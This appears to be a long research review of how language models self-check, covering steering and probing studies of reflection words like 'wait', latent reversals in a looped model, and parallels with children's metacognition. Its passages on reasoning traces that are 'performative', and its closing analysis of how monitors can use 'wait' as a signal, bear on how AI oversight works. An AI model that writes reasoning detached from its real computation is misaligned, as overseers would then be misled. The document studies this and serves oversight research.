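The steering vector v is often the model's average internal state when a behaviour such as backtracking occurs minus its average state when it doesn't. If adding v to the model's internal state makes it backtrack more, that direction can influence backtracking. But steering doesn't show whether the model's state moves in that direction without intervention, so researchers also need probes.

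Probing a model's hidden states and intervening on them can give different results. Yuan and colleagues found that a probe could predict wrong answers from the state after the first step of a solution, scoring 0.79 against 0.59 for a classifier that read the text of that step. Yet steering away from the probe's "error" direction raised accuracy by four points at most. When they blended hidden states from a correct solution into a 3-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. The blending test is weak evidence for this, because the transplanted states may not have fitted the rest of the computation, and a model disrupted in that way would fail whether or not it normally used the signal.

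### A base model that almost never reflects

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, looked for self-reflection in Qwen2.5-1.5B by searching its answers to the MATH-500 problems for "wait", "reconsider", "try again" and similar terms. About 0.6% of the answers contained one. In the example they print, the term is in a heading, "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences". The model answers 2, but the correct answer is 504.

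Three answers are too few to study, so the researchers elicited more. They took reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which reflects in nearly all its answers, and cut each trace just before a reflective word. Given the cut traces, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote a reflective word in 18.6% of cases.

This shows that the base model can produce reflection in a suitable context, but not that it recognised a reason to reflect. Base models continue the style they are given, so it may have been imitating the inserted traces, which are chatty ("Okay, so I need to...") and often include "wait". Cutting the same traces at points where the distilled model did not reflect would help to distinguish these explanations.

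Zhu and colleagues then compared hidden states from tokens just before a reflective word with hidden states from the same kinds of token, such as a full stop, that had no reflection in the next 100 tokens. They plotted the states with UMAP, a method that reduces long lists of numbers to points on a two-dimensional map. The two groups overlapped in the early layers and separated in the later ones, in the base model as well as the distilled one.

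Some of this separation is unavoidable. A model chooses its next token from its last hidden state, so a state that produces "wait" must differ from one that produces something else. The separation in the middle layers is more informative because it appears before the model chooses the token. But a map gives only a visual impression, and a probe scored on unseen examples would be a stronger test.

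### Moving along the reflection direction

The researchers used the difference between the two groups' averages as a steering vector. They changed each state by

h′ = h + α(h·v)v,

so the push was larger when the state already had a large component along v. They chose α on a tenth of the data. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered towards reflection | Tokens, unsteered | Tokens, steered |
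|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 84.1% | 87.4% | 4,755 | 9,458 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 92.7% | 93.5% | 3,585 | 8,959 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.5% | 36.9% | 1,515 | 1,836 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8% | 56.8% | 1,294 | 2,671 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0% | 57.7% | 1,613 | 2,887 |

Steering the distilled models the other way shortened their answers by 11% to 32% across three benchmarks and lowered their accuracy by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

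Extra length alone doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers lengthened Qwen2.5-7B's answers by appending "wait", it used 3,986 tokens and reached only 46.0%. However, the main results give accuracy and length but not how often the steered models reflected, so steering may have helped in some other way. The unsteered Qwen scores are also low. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports 39.1% and 63.9% for unsteered Qwen2.5 models of the same two sizes, higher than Zhu and colleagues got with steering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, the unsteered Qwen models scored 5.7% and 16.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Many of their answers were probably missing or unreadable, and steering may have helped partly by getting the models to finish properly.

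In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction that the base model Llama-3.1-8B represents but does not use for backtracking. They ran the same reasoning traces through this model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled model derived from it, and computed a backtracking vector from each model's states about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. The two vectors were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction). Adding either vector made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither had this effect on the base model.

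Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation. It is unclear what that representation encodes. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait", and it is a poor probe for backtracking because it is also present in much of the text where the model doesn't backtrack. Random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" more often, though less than the vector did, so steering experiments need a random direction as a control.

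The results for the two model families are compatible. Zhu and colleagues mainly measured accuracy and length, while Ward and colleagues counted two words. Steering could improve a model's answers without making it write either word. Qwen base models also wrote more reflective phrases than Llama base models to begin with.

Steering also almost surely puts a model in a state that no prompt produces exactly. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove this under fairly general assumptions in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. There are only countably many possible prompts, so they reach only scattered points in the space of hidden states, and adding a vector almost never lands on another of those points. The theorem covers only exact matches, so it applies to tiny pushes as well as large ones and doesn't show how abnormal a steered state is. In tests on three models, though, the nearest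 prompts the researchers could find still gave clearly different states. The 18.6% in Zhu and colleagues' experiment doesn't have this problem, because they elicited it with text alone.

### Does training teach when to check, or how?

Venhoff and colleagues argue that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. To test this, they built a hybrid in which a base model writes the solution and a reasoning model determines when to change course.

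The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that finds recurring patterns in hidden states, to sort 430,122 sentences from reasoning traces into 5 to 50 categories. Ten to twenty categories described the traces reasonably well. For each category, they searched for a vector that made the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model had written. As the base model worked through a problem, the reasoning model processed its text, and the reasoning model's hidden states determined which vector to add and when.

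The first version of the paper reported that hybrids recovered up to 91% of the gap in accuracy between base and reasoning models. A later version narrowed this claim. Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from base models, but about 8% for four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues now conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while fine-tuning on another model's traces also changes the mechanisms themselves. They acknowledge that the low result for distilled models may instead be because their vectors capture those models badly.

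Control experiments on two of the Open-Reasoner-Zero models suggest that both the vectors and the timing matter. Recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% when the hybrid added vectors from random categories. With random directions, the hybrid did worse than the base model. Adding the vectors at random positions gave a recovery of −8% for the small model and 28% for the large one.

The 76% is still hard to interpret. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on grade-school problems in the first version and about 69.5% in the later one. Much of the gap in the later version may therefore come from unfinished or badly presented answers, as it may in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

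The evidence also has less to do with self-checking than the paper's title suggests. The hybrids worked best for the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, whose largest model hardly ever writes "wait", and worst for the distilled models, which write it often.

### The few decisions that reinforcement learning changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with zero-RL, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token. These replacements occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain.

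The trained model always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. Substituting the trained model's tokens at later points where the two models disagreed added another 5.2 percentage points. When the researchers kept the opening but used the base model's own most probable token at those points, they got less than a third of that extra gain, so most of it came from the trained model's particular choices.

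These choices included reflective words, but forcing the base model to write such words by rule lowered its accuracy. When the researchers made it write "Wait" whenever it was about to put a section heading straight after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Another rule inserted the word whenever it was among the five most probable tokens, and accuracy was 6.25%. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response without being forced. Some of those responses may already have been going wrong, which makes "Wait" a more probable token. Even so, reflective words evidently don't help everywhere they are inserted.

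This agrees with the idea that training teaches when to check, but timing is only part of what changed. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had always failed, opening and pause words made up 2.1% of the replacements, while ordinary changes of wording made up 74.7%. The study didn't measure how much each kind contributed, and many of the wording changes may have had no effect. Zhang and colleagues propose a more direct test that would keep only the reflective replacements at the positions the trained model chose and compare them with a rule that inserts the same number.

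Their result also weakens an argument by Venhoff and colleagues, that the hybrids for Open-Reasoner-Zero steered too few tokens (about 5% to 12%) to supply the answers. If borrowing 4% of tokens can transfer nearly all of a trained model's advantage, a sparse intervention can transfer much of that model's judgement. The success of a hybrid therefore doesn't show that the base model could already do everything except decide when to do it.

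### Changing an answer without writing anything

The models in all these experiments reason in text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can reason without writing text. Huginn passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a word. Its developers varied the number of passes during training, so its output layers can produce an answer from the state after any pass.

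Cui and Ye recorded Huginn's preferred answer after each of 30 passes on 260 four-option questions. When asked what starfish are, given that they aren't fish, Huginn first settled on "fish", then changed to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye call this backtracking if one option leads for at least three passes in a row, and a different one later leads for at least three and is the final answer.

The model backtracked in 32% of cases, and its accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest. This difference is probably relative. The model switched to the right answer in 52% of reversals, so a relative difference would put accuracy in the other cases at about 39%, while a difference of 34 percentage points would put it at about 18%, which is worse than guessing.

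In 72% of reversals, Huginn abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. It abandoned the second closest in 22% and the least close in 6%. These shares add up to 100%, so either Huginn never abandoned a right answer or the breakdown excludes those cases. If it never did, reversing could only help its accuracy, because every abandoned answer was wrong and about half of the replacements were right.

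It is less clear that these reversals are checks. An early preference for "fish" may come from an unfinished calculation, rather than a conclusion that the model later tested and rejected. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined the same model on arithmetic and found little evidence of structured hidden reasoning. The two studies used different tasks and different ways of reading the states, and Cui and Ye's results come from one small model and a synthetic set of questions.

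This finding is a problem for any definition of self-checking based on words. Counting "wait" would find no checks in Huginn, yet the model reverses a settled answer in 32% of cases. In the invented pencil problem, a reader can see the second multiplication and the verdict on the first, but Cui and Ye can see only that Huginn's preferred answer changed and whether the new one is right. A definition based on internal reversals would include such cases but miss every check that confirms an answer. The result would also depend on an arbitrary threshold, since requiring five passes instead of three could lower that figure but not raise it.

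Word counts can't establish when self-checking first appears in training, because a zero-RL model that never writes "wait" might still revise its answers internally.

### Do written changes of mind match internal ones?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of change in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes to predict, at each point in a trace, the model's final choice among four options. Simple probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance, so the researchers used probes that combine information from the whole trace so far. They used another language model to mark steps that contained backtracking, reconsideration or a stated realisation.

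On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of mostly factual questions, the probes could often predict R1's final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. In one case R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed above 90%. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the probes became more accurate as the text progressed.

The researchers compared the R1 responses on MMLU-Redux in which the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end (215 of 522) with the rest. The high-confidence responses contained 0.020 written changes of mind per step, against 0.045 in the others. The abstract's claim that such changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts is therefore too strong, since the high-confidence responses had nearly half as many per step as the rest. The difference may also come from the questions, since a hard question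 can make a model both less confident and more likely to write "wait".

The timing is even less consistent. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in writing within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This pattern disappeared on GPQA Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come before the probe's shift. The results also changed substantially with the window length and the minimum size of shift counted. The text and the probe can match closely in individual traces. In one, both changed together when R1's text mentioned a difference between Python 2 and Python 3. But Boppana and colleagues found no general rule for which changes first.

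Two further studies looked at what models write after they have internally committed to an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that, in three models, "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after that point. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps written after commitment. The answer never changed, and in 90.1% of the steps the model's probability for it barely moved. The paper takes this as evidence that the steps were empty continuation, not checking. It is good evidence that the steps had no effect on the answer, but a successful check of an answer that already had a high probability would also leave the answer the same and its probability nearly unchanged.

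### Following internal states through training

Most of these studies compare finished models, so they can't show when anything they measure first appeared. One exception is *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), which followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. The researchers planted arithmetic errors in the model's correct solutions and trained a new probe at each checkpoint to detect them. The model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The probes' scores for one kind of error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, with no clear trend, and scores for two other kinds followed the same pattern.

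A probe at the final answer could tell early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93, but at the reasoning steps it was near chance. So in this run, reinforcement learning improved the answers without making errors easier to read from the hidden states. But the improvement was only 3.3 points, and the first checkpoint was already 200 steps into training, on a model that had been fine-tuned before. A longer run that changed the model's behaviour more might give a different result. *CLUE* (2025) found that hidden states separated right from wrong solutions more clearly in two models tuned with reinforcement learning than in two fine-tuned ones, but those models also differ in other ways.

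Bangera and Gupta suggest that a probe trained on the base model should keep working at later checkpoints, but their experiment doesn't test this because they trained new probes for each checkpoint. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that reinforcement learning can rotate the direction a probe reads while a retrained probe stays just as accurate. An old probe would then lose accuracy even though the information was still there. The paper also cites a study in which old probes stayed largely reliable, so researchers have to test both an old probe and a new one.

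During pretraining, information can become readable in a model's hidden states before the model acts on it. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a probe could detect from Pythia's hidden states whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural before the model's output reflected the difference. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found the same order on all eight tasks, with probes extracting right answers that the models could not yet produce. Part of this gap may come from the probes' own training on labelled examples. If self-checking develops in the same order, a probe would detect it earlier in training than any test of the model's writing. None of these studies tracked a reflection direction, like the one Zhu and colleagues found, from early pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning.

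## What research on children's self-monitoring adds

Researchers can sometimes read information about an error from a model's hidden states before that information affects what the model writes. Developmental psychologists have measured a similar gap in children. By the age of one, infants react differently to their right and wrong choices, but children can't reliably say how sure they are until about three or four. Psychologists call keeping track of one's own knowledge and mistakes metacognition. Their methods are at least as useful here as their findings, because psychologists have had to decide what counts as error detection in someone who can't report it, and what would show that an ability had appeared suddenly.

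### Infants and toddlers

Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, first tested 29 infants aged 18 months. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, waited 3 to 12 seconds and asked the infant to point to the correct box. The infant then searched the chosen box, but the toy was in a pocket out of reach, so the search failed even after a correct choice. Infants searched longer when they had chosen correctly.

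The infants may simply have searched longer when they remembered the hiding place well, without evaluating their choice. If so, they should have searched for less time after a longer wait, because memories fade. But the length of the wait had no significant effect by itself, and search times differed between right and wrong choices only after the 3-second wait, the only one at which infants chose better than chance. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence against the simpler explanation, since memory could also vary from trial to trial after the same wait.

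In a second experiment, 22 infants sometimes received a box they couldn't open. They could ask a caregiver to open it or reach for the other box. After the short wait, they stuck with their choice more often when it was right, so they were using whatever information they had about it.

The third experiment recorded brain activity in 12-month-olds. A face flashed on one side of a screen, and the infant's first look counted as a choice. In adults, a mistake produces a brief dip in electrical activity over the front of the head about a tenth of a second later. In the infants, the dip came about four tenths of a second after the look and was larger when the look was wrong. This difference appeared only when the face had stayed on screen long enough for them to choose better than chance. A second signal, which accompanies conscious error detection in adults, did not appear, though the infants'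 eye movements may have hidden it.

All three experiments compared reactions to right and wrong choices, the control missing from Essential AI's planted-error test. They also checked that the difference disappeared when the infants were guessing. The equivalent check for a checkpoint would use questions on which it does no better than chance. If it still expressed more doubt after wrong answers, it would probably be reacting to some other cue, such as a fraction where the answer should be a whole number.

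Toddlers also ask for help selectively. *Two-year-olds' visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring* (Leckey, Selmeczy and Ghetti, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that 20-month-olds turn to a caregiver more often when a memory decision is hard, and that two-and-a-half-year-olds ask for help more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Some psychologists see this as an early form of metacognition. Others think toddlers are only avoiding a risky choice, with no awareness of their own memory.

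Leckey and her colleagues tested whether such early behaviour leads to later self-monitoring. They showed pictures to 176 children aged 25 to 34 months, then asked them to pick the familiar picture in each of several pairs. A year later, 157 of the children returned for a similar task and also rated how sure they were of each answer. Children who had looked back and forth between the pictures more often in the first task gave confidence ratings in the second that better separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Looking back and forth when they had no decision to make did not predict better confidence ratings.

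The link was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.25), and the predicted ability was barely present. As a group, the three-year-olds were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Leckey and colleagues also point out that looking back and forth may help children gather evidence without itself being a form of self-monitoring.

### When children can say that they don't know

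In a standard test of spoken reports, a child sees several toys and knows that one of them is now in a box, but not which one. When an experimenter asks whether they know what is in the box, children up to about age six often say yes.

In *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) gave children a reason to answer accurately. A partner who could win a sticker by naming the hidden toy asked the child, "Do you know which animal it is?" Three-year-olds admitted they didn't know in 81% of trials when a blurry window hid the toy, and in 2% when they could see it clearly. In two earlier studies with the standard test, three-year-olds had admitted ignorance in 22% and 30% of trials.

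It is less clear why the children did so much better. The rate was 63% when the researchers replaced the blurry window with a solid wall and 45% when they also removed the partner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The partner may therefore have mattered less than other features of the game, such as the visible contrast between trials in which the child could and couldn't see the toy.

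The same ability thus seems to appear at age three or age six, depending on how the experimenter asks. Tests of model checkpoints have the same problem, since the ability may have appeared before the first checkpoint that passes.

Children can also act uncertain about things they say they know. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* (2016), three- and four-year-olds who only partly knew what was in a box were less willing to tell another person and made more gestures of uncertainty. Yet they claimed to know when the experimenter asked them directly.

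### Overconfidence in the early school years

Children find it easier to admit that they haven't seen a toy than to judge whether an answer they remember is right. In *Stop and think*, Wacker and Roebers (2022) had 393 children learn pairs of pictures, take a test and rate their confidence in each answer. Kindergartners averaged 0.29 and second graders 0.19 on a scale where 0 means confidence matches accuracy and 1 is the greatest possible overconfidence.

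Some of the children had to wait eight seconds before each rating while an animated character paused to think. Their confidence was 1.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with a difference of 0.6 points for children who could respond at once. The effect was small compared with the variation among children. It is also ambiguous in the same way as the effect of the instruction to "reconsider" in *The Illusion of Insight*, because the animation gave children more time and also suggested that they should think again.

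Bayard, van Loon and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental Improvements and Persisting Difficulties in Children's Metacognitive Monitoring and Control Skills*, studied what children do when they doubt an answer. They taught 305 children the meanings of Japanese characters, tested them, and then let them keep or withdraw each answer. Children gained one point for each right answer they kept, lost three for each wrong answer they kept, and scored zero for each answer they withdrew.

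| Group | Test answers that were right | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 45% | 63% | 48% |
| The same children a year later | 62% | 71% | 30% |
| Fourth graders | 55% | 67% | 33% |
| The same children a year later | 68% | 71% | 22% |

Under these rules, a child should keep an answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Judging from the averages, the second graders at first lost about half a point per question, so they would have done better to withdraw every answer. They withdrew nearly half of their answers, including over a third of the right ones, whereas some models approve all their answers after reinforcement learning. The children were too optimistic about their wrong answers and poor at choosing which answers to withdraw.

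Bayard and colleagues compared the children who returned a year later with 144 others of the same age who were new to the task. They concluded that the returning children's better confidence ratings mostly reflected development, while their better decisions about which answers to keep seemed to come from familiarity with the task. Practice effects are easier to avoid with checkpoints, because testing a saved model doesn't change it. They can arise only if the test questions get into the data for later training.

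Children get better at acting on their self-monitoring at around age six. Holstein, Theobald and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Conflict Monitoring Abilities Predict Children's Revision of an Intuitive Theory*, review studies in which six- and seven-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, spent more time on difficult material, and also learned more when they guessed an answer before seeing the right one. In their own study, 177 children aged five to nine predicted which of two objects would displace more water. Many children wrongly expect the heavier object to displace more. Older children hesitated more before wrong predictions, and their pupils widened more when the result surprised them. Children with stronger reactions gave up the misconception faster.

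These children saw the right result after every prediction, so the study is about learning from feedback, not unaided self-correction. Children also start school at about six, so it is hard to separate the effects of age from those of teaching. The same problem arises with OLMo-3, because its data and behaviour changed at the same time during mid-training.

### Three accounts of how children change

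Jean Piaget held that children's thinking develops through a fixed series of stages, each of which reorganises how they reason about many kinds of problem. In the conservation task, his best-known evidence, an experimenter shows a child two equal balls of clay and rolls one into a sausage. A younger child says the sausage now weighs more, while an older one says the weight hasn't changed.

In Robert Siegler's overlapping-waves theory, children use several strategies over a long period, and how often they use each one rises and falls. A child learning to add, for example, may count from one, count up from the larger number or recall the answer, and may solve the same sum in different ways on different days. A new strategy can therefore have a definite first use even though the child's overall behaviour changes gradually.

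Annette Karmiloff-Smith studied how children come to understand what they can already do. In her account, a child first acquires a skill as a procedure, without being able to examine or explain it. The mind then repeatedly redescribes this implicit knowledge in more explicit forms, until the child can put it into words. Performance can get worse during this process. In a study with Bärbel Inhelder, young children balanced unevenly weighted blocks by feel, but somewhat older children, who had formed a theory that things balance in the middle, failed with the same blocks.

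These accounts predict different patterns in a model's training. If self-checking developed as a Piagetian stage, it should improve in mathematics, science and programming at about the same time. *To Mix or To Merge* found that better checking in mathematics did not carry over to science, which is evidence against the stage account.

The overlapping waves theory fits the training experiments better. Gandhi and colleagues and *Select and Improve* both report that the shares of coexisting strategies shifted during reinforcement learning. However, the theory fits almost any mixture of strategies, so this agreement doesn't support it strongly.

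In Karmiloff-Smith's theory of redescription, explicit knowledge develops out of implicit knowledge. This is the most tempting comparison for language models because signs of reflection inside a base model can precede any written reflection, but that order alone doesn't show that one developed from the other. A model could learn to write "I made a mistake" from its training text, while a separate process produces the internal signal that a probe detects. To support redescription, researchers would have to show that the written doubt depends on the earlier signal, for example by removing the signal and finding that the doubt disappears.

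### What would count as a stage transition

Psychologists argued for decades about whether children pass through stages, partly because they hadn't agreed on what a transition was. In 1992, Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed formal criteria for a transition from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual causes produce sudden changes. Van der Maas explains the approach in a textbook chapter, *Transitions in complex systems*.

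The simplest model with sudden jumps is the cusp. A behaviour X, such as a child's score on conservation problems, settles where

X³ = a + bX.

The variable a pushes the behaviour, X, up or down, and b determines whether X changes smoothly or in jumps. When b is zero or negative, X changes continuously with a. When b is 3, X can stay low as a rises until a reaches 2, where X jumps from −1 to 2. If a then falls, X stays high until a reaches −2, where X drops from 1 to −2. When a is between −2 and 2, both a high and a low state are stable, and X never settles between −1 and 1.

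Van der Maas and Molenaar derived several signs of such a transition, which they called catastrophe flags. This table gives their equivalents for self-checking:

| Sign | What it would look like across checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump | The rate of checking rises sharply between closely spaced checkpoints |
| Bimodal scores | At the same training step, some runs check often, others hardly ever, and few fall in between |
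| Hysteresis | A model that has begun checking continues under conditions that would not have started the habit |
| Divergence | Nearly identical runs settle into opposite habits |
| Raised variance | Rates of checking fluctuate more as the change approaches |

Researchers have most often tested models for sudden jumps. In the best-known case, the formation of induction heads, Kendiukhov reports that the jump came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training in every model with more than one layer. The closest evidence of a jump in self-checking is the spikes in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's use of "wait", which are ambiguous.

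Indirect evidence suggests that scores for simple skills can be bimodal. Baherwani and colleagues found that the scores of models with different random starts jumped at different times, so at some training steps a few runs must have had the skill while others lacked it. The sudden drops to 0% that Wen and colleagues found in OLMo-3 also look like switching between two states, though they concern resistance to misleading text. None of the checkpoint studies discussed so far tested self-checking for bimodal scores across runs, hysteresis, divergence or raised variance.

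Most of these signs can also have simpler causes. When checking is useful, the growth equation for a rare habit has only one stable state, but its curve has a steep part that can look like a jump. Runs with slightly different starting rates would reach this steep part at different times, so at a given step many would be near the bottom or the top of the curve, and the variance between runs would be high. A jump and bimodal scores together would therefore not establish a stage transition.

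Hysteresis would be stronger evidence. Researchers could gradually increase the share of training problems on which checking helps, then decrease it again. If the model kept checking at a share that had been too low to start the habit, this might be hysteresis or just slow learning. To tell which, researchers could hold the share fixed and continue training two copies, one that checks often and one that rarely does. The copies should gradually become alike if learning is slow, but remain different if there are two stable states. Even with two stable states, random variation in training could push a model into the other state early and hide the effect.

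Speekenbrink, a psychologist at University College London, has already shown how to test for bimodality, divergence and hysteresis with mixture models and hidden Markov models. Mixture models estimate whether scores come from one group or several, and hidden Markov models estimate when someone switches between groups. Researchers can also use such tests on neural networks. In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar applied tests based on catastrophe theory to a small neural network that had learned to solve balance-scale problems.

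The evidence was hard to get even with children. Van der Maas describes more than 20 years of work on the method and the conservation data, and calls it "debatable" whether he proved Piaget's theory.

### Do models and children learn in the same order?

In *Language acquisition*, an early direct comparison of how children and language models learn grammar, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 small GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. Every 100 training steps, they gave each model 96 tests of whether it assigned a higher probability to a correct phrase or sentence than to a faulty one. They compared some of the results with recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to six years.

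The models tended to learn the skills in the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between their rankings. But they didn't finish one skill before starting the next. On about 95% of the tests that the models eventually passed, scores began improving within the first 300 steps, at different rates. Evanson and colleagues call this parallel learning. It can look like a series of stages when researchers use a pass mark, because skills that improve together still reach the mark at different times.

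Only three of the tests had a counterpart in the children's data: simple sentences, questions and relative clauses. Of the 48 models, 46 learned these in the same order as children. The researchers put the probability of this happening by chance at about 10⁻³⁶, but their calculation treats the 46 models as independent matches. The models had the same architecture and training text, so their agreement mainly shows that GPT-2 reliably learns these skills in one order. That counts as only one match with the children's order, and with three skills the chance of a match is one in six.

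The two groups also had to meet different standards. A child passed by using a structure in a recorded speech sample, and these samples averaged 151 utterances. A model passed by assigning the correct sentence a higher probability in more than 55% of pairs, without having to produce the structure. Some of the models passed the hardest test without learning the grammar. They matched the verb to the nearest noun, which gives the right answer whenever that noun and the real subject are both singular or both plural. When the two differed in number, the models did no better than chance.

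Later studies have compared checkpoints with children on number skills, concepts and abstract reasoning, and have included models trained on images as well as text. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, review this work and warn that similar learning curves are only a correlation and don't establish that models and children changed through the same mechanism. Better evidence would come from altering the training data, its order or the architecture, and checking whether development changes as a theory predicts.

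Shah and colleagues are similarly cautious about treating a model's written reasoning as a record of its thinking. A longer trace on a harder problem resembles a person taking longer to respond, but it may reflect a stylistic habit. So if a model writes more "wait"s as training continues, its resemblance to a child learning to hesitate may be only superficial.

### How far the comparison holds

The best-supported parallel between children and models is the gap between internal signals and explicit reports, which researchers have measured in both. But the evidence that the signal affects behavior is stronger for infants. The 18-month-olds used their information when they decided whether to stay with a box. Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal to correct models' errors, but failed.

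Researchers also measure overconfidence in both children and language models, but its causes may be quite different. Psychologists link young children's overconfidence partly to poor impulse control. Wacker and Roebers suggest that children who can hold back a first response have more time to evaluate it. The models in *FABSVer* had a much simpler reason to approve their answers, because the reward scheme favoured approval.

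The resemblance between a child's eight-second pause and the word "Wait" inserted into a model's output is only suggestive. Both can improve performance, but the pause gives a child time to think, while one extra word gives a model only one more step of computation, so most of any benefit must come from what the model writes next. "Wait" also serves partly as a request to revise.

Children and language models seem to differ most in their exposure to corrections. Children hear adults admit mistakes, but a language model has read an enormous number of written corrections that include the error, the words of doubt and the repair. It can learn to reproduce that sequence without detecting an error. For example, the "wait" that Kou and colleagues inserted did not clearly improve accuracy.

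In children too, saying "I don't know" doesn't always go with the ability to monitor what one knows. Leckey and colleagues found that how often two-year-olds said it, according to their parents, did not predict how well they monitored their memory a year later. But in the experiments by Meyer and colleagues, three-year-olds said it when they couldn't see the toy and almost never when they could, which is good evidence that they could tell whether they knew. Before we count a model's "wait" as evidence of monitoring, we need to test in the same way whether the model writes it mainly when it has reason to doubt its work.

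## What a written self-check tells a monitor

Kou and colleagues measured how much more often a model writes "wait" after an error than after a correct step, to test whether it writes the word mainly when it has reason to doubt its work. The result matters for monitors, the people or programs that read a model's output or reasoning for signs of error or misconduct. Monitors often can't tell directly whether a step is right, so they may be inclined to treat the model's expressions of doubt as warnings.

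### The alarm test

The alarm test uses the pairs of openings described earlier, each with one correct opening and one containing a planted arithmetic error. The hit rate is the share of faulty openings followed by a reflection marker within two sentences. The false-alarm rate is the corresponding share for correct openings.

A hit rate can rise because the model has become better at telling errors from correct steps, or because it now writes "wait" more readily after everything. Signal detection theory separates these two changes with a sensitivity d′ and a criterion c:

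d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is zero when the word is equally likely to follow an error or a correct step, and it grows as the gap between the two rates widens. The criterion rises as the model writes the word less often.

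These are the results for "wait" in the released zero-RL run from OLMo-3:

| | Base model | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The connection between "wait" and errors became stronger during this training, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that it would disappear. The model also began to write the word more readily. Most of the extra hits came from the stronger connection. Even if the false-alarm rate had stayed at 19.9%, the rise in sensitivity to 1.29 would have brought the hit rate to about 67%.

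### What one "wait" is worth

Half of the openings in this test contain an error, which is far more than in a competent model's ordinary work. Suppose instead that 5% of steps are wrong. In 1,000 steps, 50 are then wrong and 950 are right, and the measured rates give:

| In 1,000 steps | Base model | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Errors followed by "wait" | 24 | 37 |
| Errors not followed by "wait" | 26 | 13 |
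| Correct steps followed by "wait" | 189 | 241 |
| Chance that a "wait" follows an error | 11% | 13% |
| Chance of an error where there is no "wait" | 3.4% | 1.8% |

Even at the end of training, about seven of every eight "wait"s follow a correct step. The word follows 13 more errors than before, but also 52 more correct steps. For a monitor, a missing "wait" has become more useful than a written one, because a step without one is now only about half as likely to be wrong as it was in the base model.

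The word "wait" is still useful for deciding which steps to review. A reviewer who examined only the 278 steps followed by "wait" at the end of the run would find 37 of the 50 errors, compared with about 14 in the same number of steps chosen at random.

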